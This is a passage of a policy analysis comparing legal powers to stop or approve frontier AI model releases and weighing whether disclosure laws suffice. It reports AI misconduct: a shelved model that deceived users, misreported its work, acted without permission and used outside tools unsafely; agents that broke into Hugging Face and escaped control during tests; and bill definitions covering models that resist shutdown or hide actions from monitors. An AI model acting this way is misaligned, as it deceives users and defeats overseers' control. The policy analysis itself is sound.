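A regulator can act if it has the legal power to change what a developer does, whether by a fine, an order, a suspension or a refusal of approval. Some of these powers are weaker than a veto. If a law sets a fixed fine for releasing a dangerous model, a rich company can pay it and keep the model on sale.

Even vetoes differ so much that knowing an agency has one is little guide to what it could do in practice. Six features matter most: what triggers the power, who decides, what happens if the regulator doesn't respond, who has to prove what, how long the decision lasts, and whether the power covers models used only by the company's own staff.

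### The six features

The trigger is the event or finding that lets officials use the power. It can be a test result, a missing document, a prediction of harm or harm that has already happened. Actual harm is the easiest to prove, but it comes too late to inform a decision about a first release.

An agency, a minister or a court can make the decision. A specialist agency probably understands the test results best. A minister can act quickly and belongs to an elected government, which also exposes the decision to politics. Judges are more independent, but most know little about AI and courts are slow. Many laws divide the work, for example by letting a minister issue an order and a judge review it.

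The default on silence is what the developer may do if the regulator has not decided in time. Under OpenAI's plan, it may launch.

The burden of proof matters because evaluations seldom give a clear answer. Suppose experts have tested a model and think there is a 30% chance that criminals will get past its safeguards within six months. The model stays off the market if the developer has to show that the chance is below 5%, but goes on sale if the agency has to show that a breach is more likely than not. Any estimate between 5% and 50% leads to opposite results under the two rules. Real laws rarely use percentages, but they have to specify which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

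A regulator's decision can last for days, for months, or until somebody reverses it. An order that expires makes officials look at the evidence again and limits the damage from a mistake. But if it expires too soon, a developer can wait it out without fixing anything.

A power that covers only release misses the dangers of internal use, such as automated AI research.

### Prior approval and stop orders

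Under prior approval, every covered model needs a decision from the agency, whether or not anyone suspects the model is dangerous. The developer applies and usually has to show that the model is safe enough. If the agency doesn't respond, the developer can't go ahead. An approval lasts until the agency withdraws it or the developer substantially changes the model. Prior approval doesn't fit internal use well, because a company has to run a model to produce the test results that the application needs.

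A stop order applies to one model that officials have singled out. The developer may release the model unless officials act, and officials have to justify the order. The order usually has an end date or conditions for lifting it. It can cover a developer's internal use of the model fairly easily, since an agency can tell a company to stop something it is already doing.

The two rules differ in who bears the consequences when the agency is slow. In the earlier example, CAISI had tested only three of five models by the six-week deadline, so the other two could go on sale. Under prior approval, those two would wait until CAISI finished at the end of week eight. The delay would hurt the developers, which would give them a reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget. Under a stop order without a waiting period, all five could launch immediately, and CAISI would be testing models that the public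 was already using.

Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so the agency needs the power to approve their release in advance, or at least a waiting period and an early look at the model.

Legislators can also combine approval requirements with stop orders. If a law requires approval but treats silence as approval after six weeks, it works much like a stop order with a six-week waiting period. A scheme's name is therefore a poorer guide to its strength than who bears the burden of proof and what happens if the regulator does not respond.

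### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a stop order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers every company that has trained a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, so a small developer not subject to most of the bill's inspections could still receive an order.

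The Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, makes the decision. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would receive the developers' reports, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

A case might begin with a verification organisation, the licensed firm that a very large developer must hire. If the organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

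The Secretary would normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can skip this step, but must explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

The Secretary can then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without waiting for a finished technical assessment. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It must describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them, and any corrective action the developer could take to remove the danger.

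Suppose a company receives a provisional order on 1 March. It has until 11 March to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the application to hold the hearing and decide. If the company applies on the last day, the decision is due by 10 April. The order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. Applying sooner can shorten the order. If the company applied on 2 March, it would get its decision by 1 April, and the order would lapse a week later, on 8 April.

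At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal procurement rules use it to mean information sufficient to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low bar. The Secretary also appoints the hearing officer, so the hearing takes place within the department that issued the order.

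A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk that states the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary must issue the final order while the provisional one is still in force. If the company has asked for a hearing and the Secretary never decides, there can be no final order and the restrictions end on 15 April. The Secretary can't renew the restrictions with a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

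A final order lasts 90 days. If the Secretary issued it on 14 April, it would lapse on 13 July, about four and a half months after the case began. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The company can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the company has met the stated conditions or the danger is no longer imminent.

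Courts have a limited role. They cannot review a provisional order until a final one is issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looks at the evidence. It can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This is the usual test for American agencies, and it gives the Secretary considerable discretion on technical questions.

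Congress would hear about every order within three days and about its end within seven. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders and renewals, with redactions, but not provisional orders, so a model might disappear without an official explanation to users.

The penalties for defying an order are far heavier than those for failing to report. A developer would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully defied an order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Attorney General could also obtain an injunction without showing irreparable harm, which American courts normally require.

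An order could restrict certain users or purposes, or apply only to versions without a particular safeguard, rather than shut a model down completely. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its output. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not obviously cover a stranger who had already downloaded published weights, so an order could stop further publication without recalling those copies.

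### A dangerous model with no attack in sight

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in three weeks. Tests show that it would save a trained biologist months of work on a dangerous pathogen, and testers got past its safeguards in two days. Nobody knows of a group that wants to use it this way, and an attack would probably take a year to prepare.

It is unclear whether section 8 would apply. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in the state laws. Read literally, the bill requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the deaths could come later. The risk from this model would arguably be present as soon as the public could use it, even if an attack was a year away.

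The company's lawyers would answer that this makes "imminent" meaningless, because almost every catastrophic risk from a released model would then count as an emergency. They could also point out that Congress wrote a short, fast procedure with little judicial review, which makes more sense for a danger that is days or weeks away. A court could well agree. The bill's sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether the harm itself must be imminent or only the risk.

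On the narrow reading, the Secretary could not stop the launch under section 8. If the company was large enough to need a verification organisation, the verifier could report that the safeguards were inadequate and recommend better ones, but the bill does not expressly require the company to adopt them. The Under Secretary could use the bill's rulemaking powers to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce a framework. These steps might constrain future launches, but writing a rule takes much longer than three weeks.

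Read literally, the bill gives the Secretary something close to a general veto. The Secretary could stop this model and keep renewing the order while its safeguards remained weak. The bill's effect on release therefore depends heavily on one badly drafted definition.

The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but only from orders based on that risk. An official who cited a different danger and used an older law, such as export controls, might avoid the hearing and the time limits.

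### Anthropic's options

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act.

The framework argues that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offers legislators a set of options that they can combine and could introduce in a lighter form at first.

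An agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

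The agency could seek three remedies: a fine for releasing a model without adequately reducing its risks, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Anthropic's trigger is broader than section 8 in that it doesn't require an attack to be imminent. If the independent evaluator agreed that the model in the biologist example posed a significant risk, the agency would have grounds to act even though nobody was planning to misuse the model.

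It is narrower in another respect. Under an option the framework calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not seek a remedy based on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose CAISI's tests showed that the model would help the biologist, but the developer and its evaluator both judged the safeguards good enough. The agency could then act only if it found something wrong with the documents, or with the evaluator's qualifications, independence, time or access. A government with better information than the evaluator, perhaps from its intelligence services, might be unable to use it. Anthropic does suggest that a government body could eventually take over the evaluator's role, which would largely remove this problem.

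The timing is also weak, because the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed" and an overall risk report is due only every six months. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before the agency had a case against the company. The ban would then apply to the company's next models, while the dangerous one stayed on sale except in extreme cases. This would still put pressure on a company that releases a new model every few months, but it would do little about open weights.

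A developer might also soften its risk assessment because a frank one could be used against it, or it might look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic proposes penalizing materially misleading statements and protecting whistleblowers. It also suggests the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers when the stakes are high.

Legislators could limit the agency further by making it go to court for every remedy. The agency would have to prove the violation, and a judge would decide whether to fine the company or forbid a release. For an imminent danger, the law could either fast-track the case or allow a temporary restriction that expired after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option is to require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and to let developers challenge remedies in expedited court proceedings.

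The options range from a court-imposed fine, the weakest, to an agency that can forbid releases on its own authority. Anthropic would be subject to these rules itself, so it has an interest both in a regulator that its competitors can't ignore and in one with limited discretion.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, a graduated set of powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

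Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can also evaluate one of the largest models to investigate a systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must provide access, including to the source code if necessary. These are information rights, but they are much stronger than those in the American state laws.

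Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article's term is "requesting", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so in practice these requests are orders. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond first, except in urgent cases. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

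Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A developer that defied an order under the FRONTIER Act would owe a similar sum after 60 days. The Commission can fine a developer for withholding information or access as well as for ignoring a measure under Article 93.

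The EU does not require approval before release, and the act sets no fixed time limit for an order to withdraw a model. The danger need not be imminent. The developer can challenge the order in the EU courts, but it stands in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. In the biologist example, the Commission could open an evaluation as soon as it learned of the test results, but it would have to substantiate its concern before demanding better safeguards. Three weeks would probably be too short for that, so the company might launch the model first and receive an order to restrict it later.

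The EU's AI Act gives the Commission little power over a developer's internal use of a model. The act applies to models on the EU market, and the measures in Article 93 limit a model's availability there. Developers of the largest models do have to assess systemic risks throughout development, but the Commission could not intervene if a company used a model internally in California and never offered it in Europe.

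The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the act, mainly to delay its separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The proposal did not change the 2026 date for enforcement against general-purpose models. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, which is little time to request documents, evaluate a model and hear the developer, so it is too early to say how readily it will use its strongest power.

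### A court, a vetting body and a kill switch

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that found SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, would bring in a judge much sooner than the FRONTIER Act would. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, named senior officials could halt the development, internal use or release of a model, or recall it. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

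The emergency power might not cover the biologist example, for the same reason as section 8. But ARI would also have the government set binding minimum standards for safety frameworks, including the conditions under which a developer must stop. If the government and the company disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI recommends halting further development or release until they resolve the dispute. This would reverse the usual default of a stop order, under which the developer can continue until the government intervenes. It is probably the stronger half of the plan, though ARI does not explain in detail how the halt would work.

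*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes something closer to prior approval. Either CAISI or a licensed private verifier would decide whether each frontier model is safe before the public could use it, and a model that failed could not be released. The decision would be time-limited and reversible where possible, and CAISI would receive at least $100 million a year. Sexton also makes the good point that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide, before a launch, whether a model should be blocked.

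The plan would stop the model in the biologist example if the reviewer judged its safeguards inadequate. But it is only an outline, with no deadline for a decision and no rule for what happens if the reviewer misses one. That rule would be among the most important clauses in an actual bill. A compulsory review that can prevent a release is a veto in the ordinary sense, although Sexton writes that the goal is not to give the government "a standing veto". Sexton's point seems to be that the government already blocks models informally and should do it by published rules.

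The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mainly about shutting down models that are already running. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Large AI companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

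These incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, concealing its actions from a monitoring system, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. They also include a loss of control, which the bill defines broadly as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the power covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident, not just a dangerous capability, so the Secretary would have no grounds to act against the model in the biologist example until something had gone wrong.

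The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. This could be a serious gap, because several of the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in September 2026 happened while the companies were testing their agents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The government could reply that an agent that reaches a stranger's computer is no longer in a test, but the bill should specify this.

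A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request would be denied if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would have no end date, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill lets the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony. But the bill covers only technology that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so an unreleased model would probably fall outside it.

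California has not revived the idea of requiring a kill switch since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The two AI safety laws he signed in September 2026 deal with outside evaluators and auditors, and neither includes such a requirement, as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports.

### Status and comparison

The American schemes remain proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and it had gone no further by early September. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's six sponsors, had hoped a committee would amend and vote on it in September. The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is also a House bill.

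CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked the Speaker in September to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Lau and colleagues write that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that only a planned Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027.

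The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects more support for strict regulation among the new members but notes that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. The prospect of a veto favours narrow emergency powers over prior approval, at least while Trump is in office.

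| Scheme | Trigger | Who decides | If the regulator is silent | Burden of proof | How long it lasts | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce; a court can review final orders | Release goes ahead; a provisional order lapses | Secretary, with "adequate evidence" | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Covered |
| Anthropic's options | Any of four violations | Agency, or a court at its request | Release goes ahead | Agency | Ban lasts until the developer corrects the violation | Unclear |
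| EU AI Act | Breach of duties or a systemic risk | European Commission; EU courts can review | Release goes ahead | Commission | No fixed limit | Mostly not covered |
| ARI's emergency order | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials, then a court | Release goes ahead; an order lapses | Government, with substantial evidence | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court | Covered |
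| Third Way's vetting plan | Every planned release of a frontier model | CAISI or a licensed verifier | Not specified | Not specified | Time-limited, period not specified | Safety reviews during development; the block applies to release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security; an appeals court can review | Release goes ahead; an unanswered appeal to the Secretary fails | Secretary must determine that an incident occurred | No fixed limit | Probably only models also offered to others |

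## The argument that information is enough

Only the EU has a law written to let a regulator pull a frontier model from the market. American law on frontier models mostly makes developers disclose information, and its supporters think that is a sensible place to start. Their reasoning can be set out in four premises:

1. Developers respond to costs.
2. Disclosure makes a reckless release more expensive, because customers, investors, insurers, staff, courts and existing regulators react to what they learn.
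3. These costs are large enough to change decisions about release.
4. If they turn out to be too small, legislators can use the evidence to add stronger powers.

If all this is true, a safety agency can leave the release decision with the developer, and nobody has to define an acceptable risk in advance or delay harmless models. Weak disclosure may be tolerable for a while if legislators act quickly, and they may not need to if disclosure already deters reckless releases, but the argument fails if disclosure is too weak and legislators are too slow.

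### Who argues this

Few people hold that information will always be enough. In the Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi et al. argue that it is enough for now. They warn that a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. The evidence that SB 53 gathers is meant to ease this dilemma. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they expect many governments to want proof of safety testing before allowing a model's release.

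The approach comes from the June 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. According to CSIS, the report presents transparency as a way to advance research on frontier AI safety.

Companies have also made versions of the argument, though the two most prominent have moved in opposite directions. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. By June 2026, OpenAI wanted compulsory testing without a veto. The framework Anthropic offered legislators in 2025 consisted mainly of disclosure duties, and CSIS counts it among the lightest of the nine it compared. A year later, Anthropic proposed binding powers. OpenAI could justify its shift by saying that nobody had tried a disclosure law in 2023, and Anthropic could justify its own by saying that nobody had seen Mythos in 2025.

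### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies clearly respond to some pressures, but it is less clear whether a developer will give up a valuable launch for safety reasons when no regulator requires it. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI did so in September 2026, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

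OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead of releasing this one.

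This is good evidence that bad test results can stop a launch without an order from anyone. Anthropic had shown similar restraint in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence for disclosure, because the company found the problems in its own tests and made the decision itself. Outside pressure may have helped. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up, and California was already investigating the company. But Jain's explanation was about the test results, and outsiders can't tell how much the pressure contributed.

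The commercial pressure on a developer to withhold a model also depends on what is wrong with it. OpenAI's customers would have suffered directly from a model that misreported its own work and exceeded its instructions, and many would have complained or left. A model that gives a trained biologist serious help with a pathogen may work perfectly for everybody else, so its developer has a much weaker commercial reason to hold it back.

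The publicly known cases are also likely to be a biased sample, because a company has much more reason to announce that it held back a model for safety than to publicize that it released one despite a worrying result. Zeff calls the Astra decision a rare case. Without knowing how often developers have launched after similar results, nobody can say how reliable this restraint is.

The decision was also about release, but many of the summer's incidents involved models that the public could not yet use. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as in users' hands. Cancelling a launch keeps a model away from users but does not make it safe inside the company.

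### Customers, investors, insurers and staff

Disclosure can affect a developer only through people who read the disclosures and can act on them. These readers have different reasons to care, and most care less about a catastrophe than about ordinary failures.

A business choosing between two models might read both transparency reports and avoid the model whose agents ignore instructions. That gives developers a reason to fix such faults. But the business bears almost none of the extra risk of a pandemic, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that is safer in that respect. It would also struggle to compare the reports, because each developer chooses its own thresholds. A government has more reason to choose the safer model, since it has to protect the whole public. OpenAI's proposal that federal agencies stop using unevaluated frontier systems would draw on some of the government's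 buying power.

Investors care about lawsuits, delays and lost sales, and a frank report may lead them to mark down a company's value or ask its board hard questions. But their interest is limited because shareholders can lose only what they invested. A disaster that does damage worth ten times the company's value costs them about the same as one that just bankrupts it.

An insurer might read the disclosures more carefully than anyone else, because it would have to pay for covered losses. It could charge more to cover a model with weak safeguards, or refuse to cover it. But insurance contracts have limits and exclusions, and an insurer would be most likely to exclude the very large losses that matter here. A developer can also go without insurance unless a law or an important customer requires it.

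Staff usually know of a problem before any regulator does. They can object, resign or go to the authorities, and they can hold the company to its published framework. OpenAI's researchers evidently had some influence over GPT-6.1 Astra. But staff don't need public disclosure to learn what their own company is doing. Legal protection matters more to them than publication, and neither the final RAISE Act nor the FRONTIER Act protects them.

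### California sues OpenAI

Unlike the other groups, courts and regulators can force a company to pay or to change what it does. California tried to use this power in November 2026 under laws much older than SB 53.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

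The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments that it did not have, and that it endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

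The suit supports the argument in two ways. OpenAI's public assurances gave the state grounds for a claim of deception, so published statements can have legal consequences even if the law that required or encouraged them carries small fines. Public nuisance law may also apply to a danger before the worst harm occurs, so Bonta can argue that OpenAI's testing puts a power grid at risk without waiting for an attack on one. If a judge agrees, the state will have stopped some dangerous conduct without a new statute.

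But no judge has yet ruled on the claims, and the suit came four months after the break-in. It concerns how OpenAI tests its models and would not obviously prevent the release of one. Deception claims also give companies a reason to promise less, since fewer promises make them harder to sue.

States have also sued over products already released. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June for releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Boone counts at least eight states with suits over harm to the chatbot's users. In these cases the states can point to people who have already been hurt, whereas a court asked to act before a catastrophe would have only a forecast of harm.

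The complaint also casts doubt on whether disclosure works as its supporters expect. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI says it learned of the break-in days later, from Hugging Face. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, however short the legal deadline. OpenAI later admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, the state did not get the facts even with subpoenas, a power SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services. In that case, officials may need some power to act just to be properly informed.

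### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has also used its existing authority. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. The FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A source told Curi that the commission also planned to make top executives testify.

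As the inquiry shows, a regulator's right to information need not come from an AI law. The FTC can already demand more than the three state laws let their receiving offices see. It can also go to court if it finds a violation, so its questions carry a threat of legal action that CAISI's do not. A company that receives questions from the FTC has to spend money on lawyers and executives' time, and may well be more careful about what it says in its next announcement.

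The FTC, however, can use this power only against conduct that is unfair or deceptive. A developer that accurately described a dangerous model and then released it would not have deceived anyone. The commission might still call the release unfair. A practice is unfair under federal law if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and the benefits don't outweigh that injury. A release that made a pandemic more likely might fit this definition, but the commission would have to persuade a judge to apply a rule about consumer harm to a rare disaster that might never happen.

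The FTC sent its subpoenas after the incidents, to gather evidence for possible litigation. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has agreed with other officials that unsafe systems should not be released, but the subpoenas only obtain documents and do not stop either company from releasing a model in the meantime.

### When is the cost large enough?

Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion from a new model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, perhaps by helping someone start a pandemic. The developer can lose at most $100 billion, because that is all it has. These figures are illustrative, but every company has a limit on what it can lose.

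The developer's expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It still expects a net gain of $1 billion, so it releases the model. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and other people bear nine-tenths of it.

Disclosure changes the decision only if it adds more than $1 billion to the developer's expected cost. Lost customers would have to reduce the model's earnings by more than half. This could happen if a damning report drove away governments and large businesses, but a developer that wrote its own report would probably avoid writing a damning one.

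The prospect of a lawsuit after the disaster couldn't raise the developer's expected loss enough to deter release. The $1 billion figure is already based on the courts taking everything the developer has, so clearer evidence of its recklessness wouldn't increase it. If the developer had initially expected only a 50% chance of being held responsible, its expected loss would have been $500 million. Disclosure that made responsibility certain would raise this to $1 billion, still well below the $2 billion it stood to earn.

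A court that acted before any disaster could do more to deter the developer. If the court made it hand over its profits from the model, as Bonta wants OpenAI to do with profits from risky practices, the developer would lose the $2 billion. This prospect would change the developer's decision only if it thought such an order more likely than not.

Disclosure duties can also work by making a developer test more carefully and learn something it didn't know. Suppose a compulsory test reveals that the chance of disaster is 3%, not 1%. The expected loss rises to $3 billion, and the developer cancels the launch out of self-interest. Or suppose the test points to a better safeguard, which would cut the chance from 1% to 0.1%. The developer would save $900 million in expected losses, so it would pay $300 million for the safeguard, but not $1.5 billion.

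| What disclosure or testing does | Developer's expected result | Decision | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion gain | Release | $10 billion |
| Costs the developer $600 million in sales | $400 million gain | Release | $10 billion |
| Costs the developer $1.2 billion in sales | $200 million loss | No release | None |
| Reveals that the chance of disaster is 3% | $1 billion loss | No release | None |
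| Reveals a $300 million safeguard | $1.6 billion gain with it | Release with the safeguard | $1 billion |
| Reveals a $1.5 billion safeguard | $400 million gain with it, $1 billion without | Release without the safeguard | $10 billion |

Information is most useful when a danger costs little to fix. The vulnerabilities that the UK institute reported to OpenAI and Anthropic fit this pattern, since a company can often repair a weak filter without giving up its launch. Information does much less when safety is expensive. In the last row, spending $1.5 billion would reduce expected harm by $9 billion, but the developer would receive only $900 million of that benefit.

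With a $100 billion ceiling, the developer cancels the launch only if the chance of disaster is above 2%. If it had to bear the full $1 trillion, it would cancel at anything above 0.2%. Between these figures, it releases the model even though the expected harm exceeds its own earnings. Customers benefit too, so a 1% risk could still be worth taking on average if all the benefits together came to more than $10 billion. But the developer's decision doesn't depend on whether the total benefits exceed the expected harm.

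Real companies don't decide purely on averages. Directors may fear a 1% chance of bankruptcy more than its average cost suggests, and the people who run these companies presumably don't want to cause mass deaths. Either concern could stop the launch without any disclosure. Competition, however, pushes developers toward launching. If the developer would also lose $3 billion of later business to a rival by waiting, disclosure would have to add more than $4 billion to the expected cost of launching, four times as much as before.

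### Adding powers later

Supporters of disclosure can accept all this and reply that legislators can strengthen a law that proves too weak. After several years of reports, a safety agency would know which dangers were real and which tests predicted them, and legislators could then write a narrower and better veto power than they could today.

States have already strengthened their information rights. According to CSIS, California legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. A year later, Illinois made an annual audit compulsory, and California followed in September 2026 with laws on outside evaluators and auditors. These changes came within about a year of SB 53, which is quick for legislation.

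None of them added a power over release. CSIS finds that the states' heaviest proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies strongly influence what passes, and they have most reason to resist a power to block releases. Even their support may not be enough to pass a bill. Barmann notes that in mid-November a comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress, although OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. Congress had seen months of incidents by then, so a lack of evidence was hardly the only obstacle.

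Presidents can move faster than legislatures. In October, after Anthropic's models had misused government systems, a task force appointed by President Trump announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately, according to Curi. But an announcement is easier to challenge or reverse than a statute, and making rules this way skips much of the gradual evidence-gathering that disclosure was meant to allow.

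Even a willing legislature takes time to act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public summary of its incident reports is due in January 2027. If legislators responded with a bill that passed that autumn and took effect in January 2028, the state would have had two years of disclosure without the power the bill grants. At an illustrative rate of 20 frontier releases a year, 40 models would have reached the public in that time.

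Disclosure laws might also collect the wrong evidence. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody is hurt, so officials could receive few reports about the problem that dominated the summer of 2026. Ziosi and colleagues' worry about entrenching bad rules applies to disclosure laws too, because legislators have to guess which facts will matter. The federal FRONTIER Act could make wrong guesses harder to correct, because it would stop states from adding duties of this kind, and states have made most of the corrections so far.

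Legislators could shorten the delay by enacting a stronger power now and having it take effect, without another vote, after a specified event, such as a government test in which a model gave novices serious help with a biological weapon. They would still have to choose the event before they had the evidence, which is what supporters of disclosure hoped to avoid.

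## The argument that information is not enough

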